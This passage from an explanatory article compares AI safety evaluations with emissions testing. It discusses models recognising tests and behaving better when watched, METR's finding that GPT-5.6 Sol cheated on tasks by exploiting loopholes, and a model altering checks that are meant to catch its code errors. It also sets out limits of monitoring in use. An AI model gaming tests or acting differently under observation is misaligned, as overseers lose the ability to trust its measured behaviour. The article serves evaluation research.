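The average can hide a worse problem, because a model may recognise the most dramatic tests most easily. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs offer a chance to do severe harm, and that the model recognises 206 runs as tests, including 95 of those 100. Only five runs then show how it behaves when it has a chance to do severe harm and has not recognised the test. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent.

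A model's awareness that it is being tested is also hard to measure. Researchers often look for it in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, rather than safer, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things in it that it would not do to a real company.

### Cheating on METR's tasks

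A model can also get a good score by exploiting flaws in a test. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model breaks the rules or uses a loophole.

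The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving the runs out discards data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. R&D World reports that the confidence interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

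How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. In an invented example, a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, cheating five times and failing three times. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if those runs are left out and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The task falls within the model's 50 percent time horizon only under the last method.

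Time horizon measures capability, while the cheating rate measures propensity and is arguably more useful for safety. Cheating also differs from evaluation awareness because cheating in a test may correctly predict how a model behaves in use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will behave worse outside it, but a model that exploits a faulty check in a test may do the same at work, for example by altering the check that is supposed to find mistakes in its code.

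### Unannounced and varied tests

The EPA's unannounced tests work because software like Volkswagen's looks for a known pattern. Unannounced tests also keep AI developers from preparing a model for the specific questions. But the model has only the test's contents to judge from, whether or not the test was announced. If it has learned what tests tend to have in common, it may recognise a new one as easily as an old one.

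Testers therefore also need to vary how realistic a test is. They could give a model an obviously artificial version of a task and a version built from real work, then compare the results. If the model did harm in 1 percent of artificial runs and 3 percent of realistic ones, they would need about 770 runs of each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That many runs is affordable for an AI model, whereas IIHS has to destroy a car for each crash test.

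A difference in the model's behaviour between the artificial and realistic versions would show that the artificial test is misleading. Finding no difference is less informative, because the model may have behaved consistently or recognised both versions as tests. Developers also have to keep the realistic version out of training, or the next model may learn to recognise it too.

### Measurement in use

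Portable equipment solved the problem of cars recognising tests by measuring the driving that regulators cared about. The nearest equivalent for AI is to check samples of a model's real work. If the same monitoring covers all of that work, even a model that knows someone may be watching can't gain much by behaving well only when watched, because the behaviour being observed is its behaviour in use.

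Not every check has to be thorough. The Court of Auditors notes that roadside sensors are less accurate than full emissions tests but usually good enough to pick out the worst cars for further testing. An AI developer could screen sessions automatically in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million sessions contain a violation, and that the screen flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Reviewers would find 900 of the violations by reading about 11,000 sessions.

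Monitoring AI models in use has two weaknesses that are less serious in road tests of cars. A dirty car pollutes a little on every trip, so testers can measure the problem before it has done much damage. An AI model may cause a disaster at its first real opportunity, and monitoring may record the disaster instead of preventing it. Monitoring also invades people's privacy because it involves reading their conversations. Measurement in use is therefore best for frequent, moderate harms. Developers still need artificial tests for rare, severe harms, but these may be the easiest tests for a model to recognise.

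### Independent testers

Neither Volkswagen nor a regulator made the road measurements that exposed the company's diesels. In Europe, carmakers could choose the firms that tested their cars, and most tests were in the carmakers' own laboratories. New European rules let outside groups with a legitimate interest run tests that count towards enforcement, though the portable equipment alone costs around €80,000.

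Outside testers are well placed to find a filter that works only during audits, particularly if they use an ordinary customer account. They have no special advantage with a model that has learned to recognise tests, because it may recognise theirs too. To investigate that, they need more access than a customer gets, such as access to the model's full reasoning and to a version without its usual safeguards.

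OpenAI gave METR both for GPT-5.6 Sol. In return, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal team had to review and approve what METR published. The report they approved was not flattering, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked METR to leave anything out. Carmakers have less control over the EPA, which can demand production cars for testing and publish the results without their permission.
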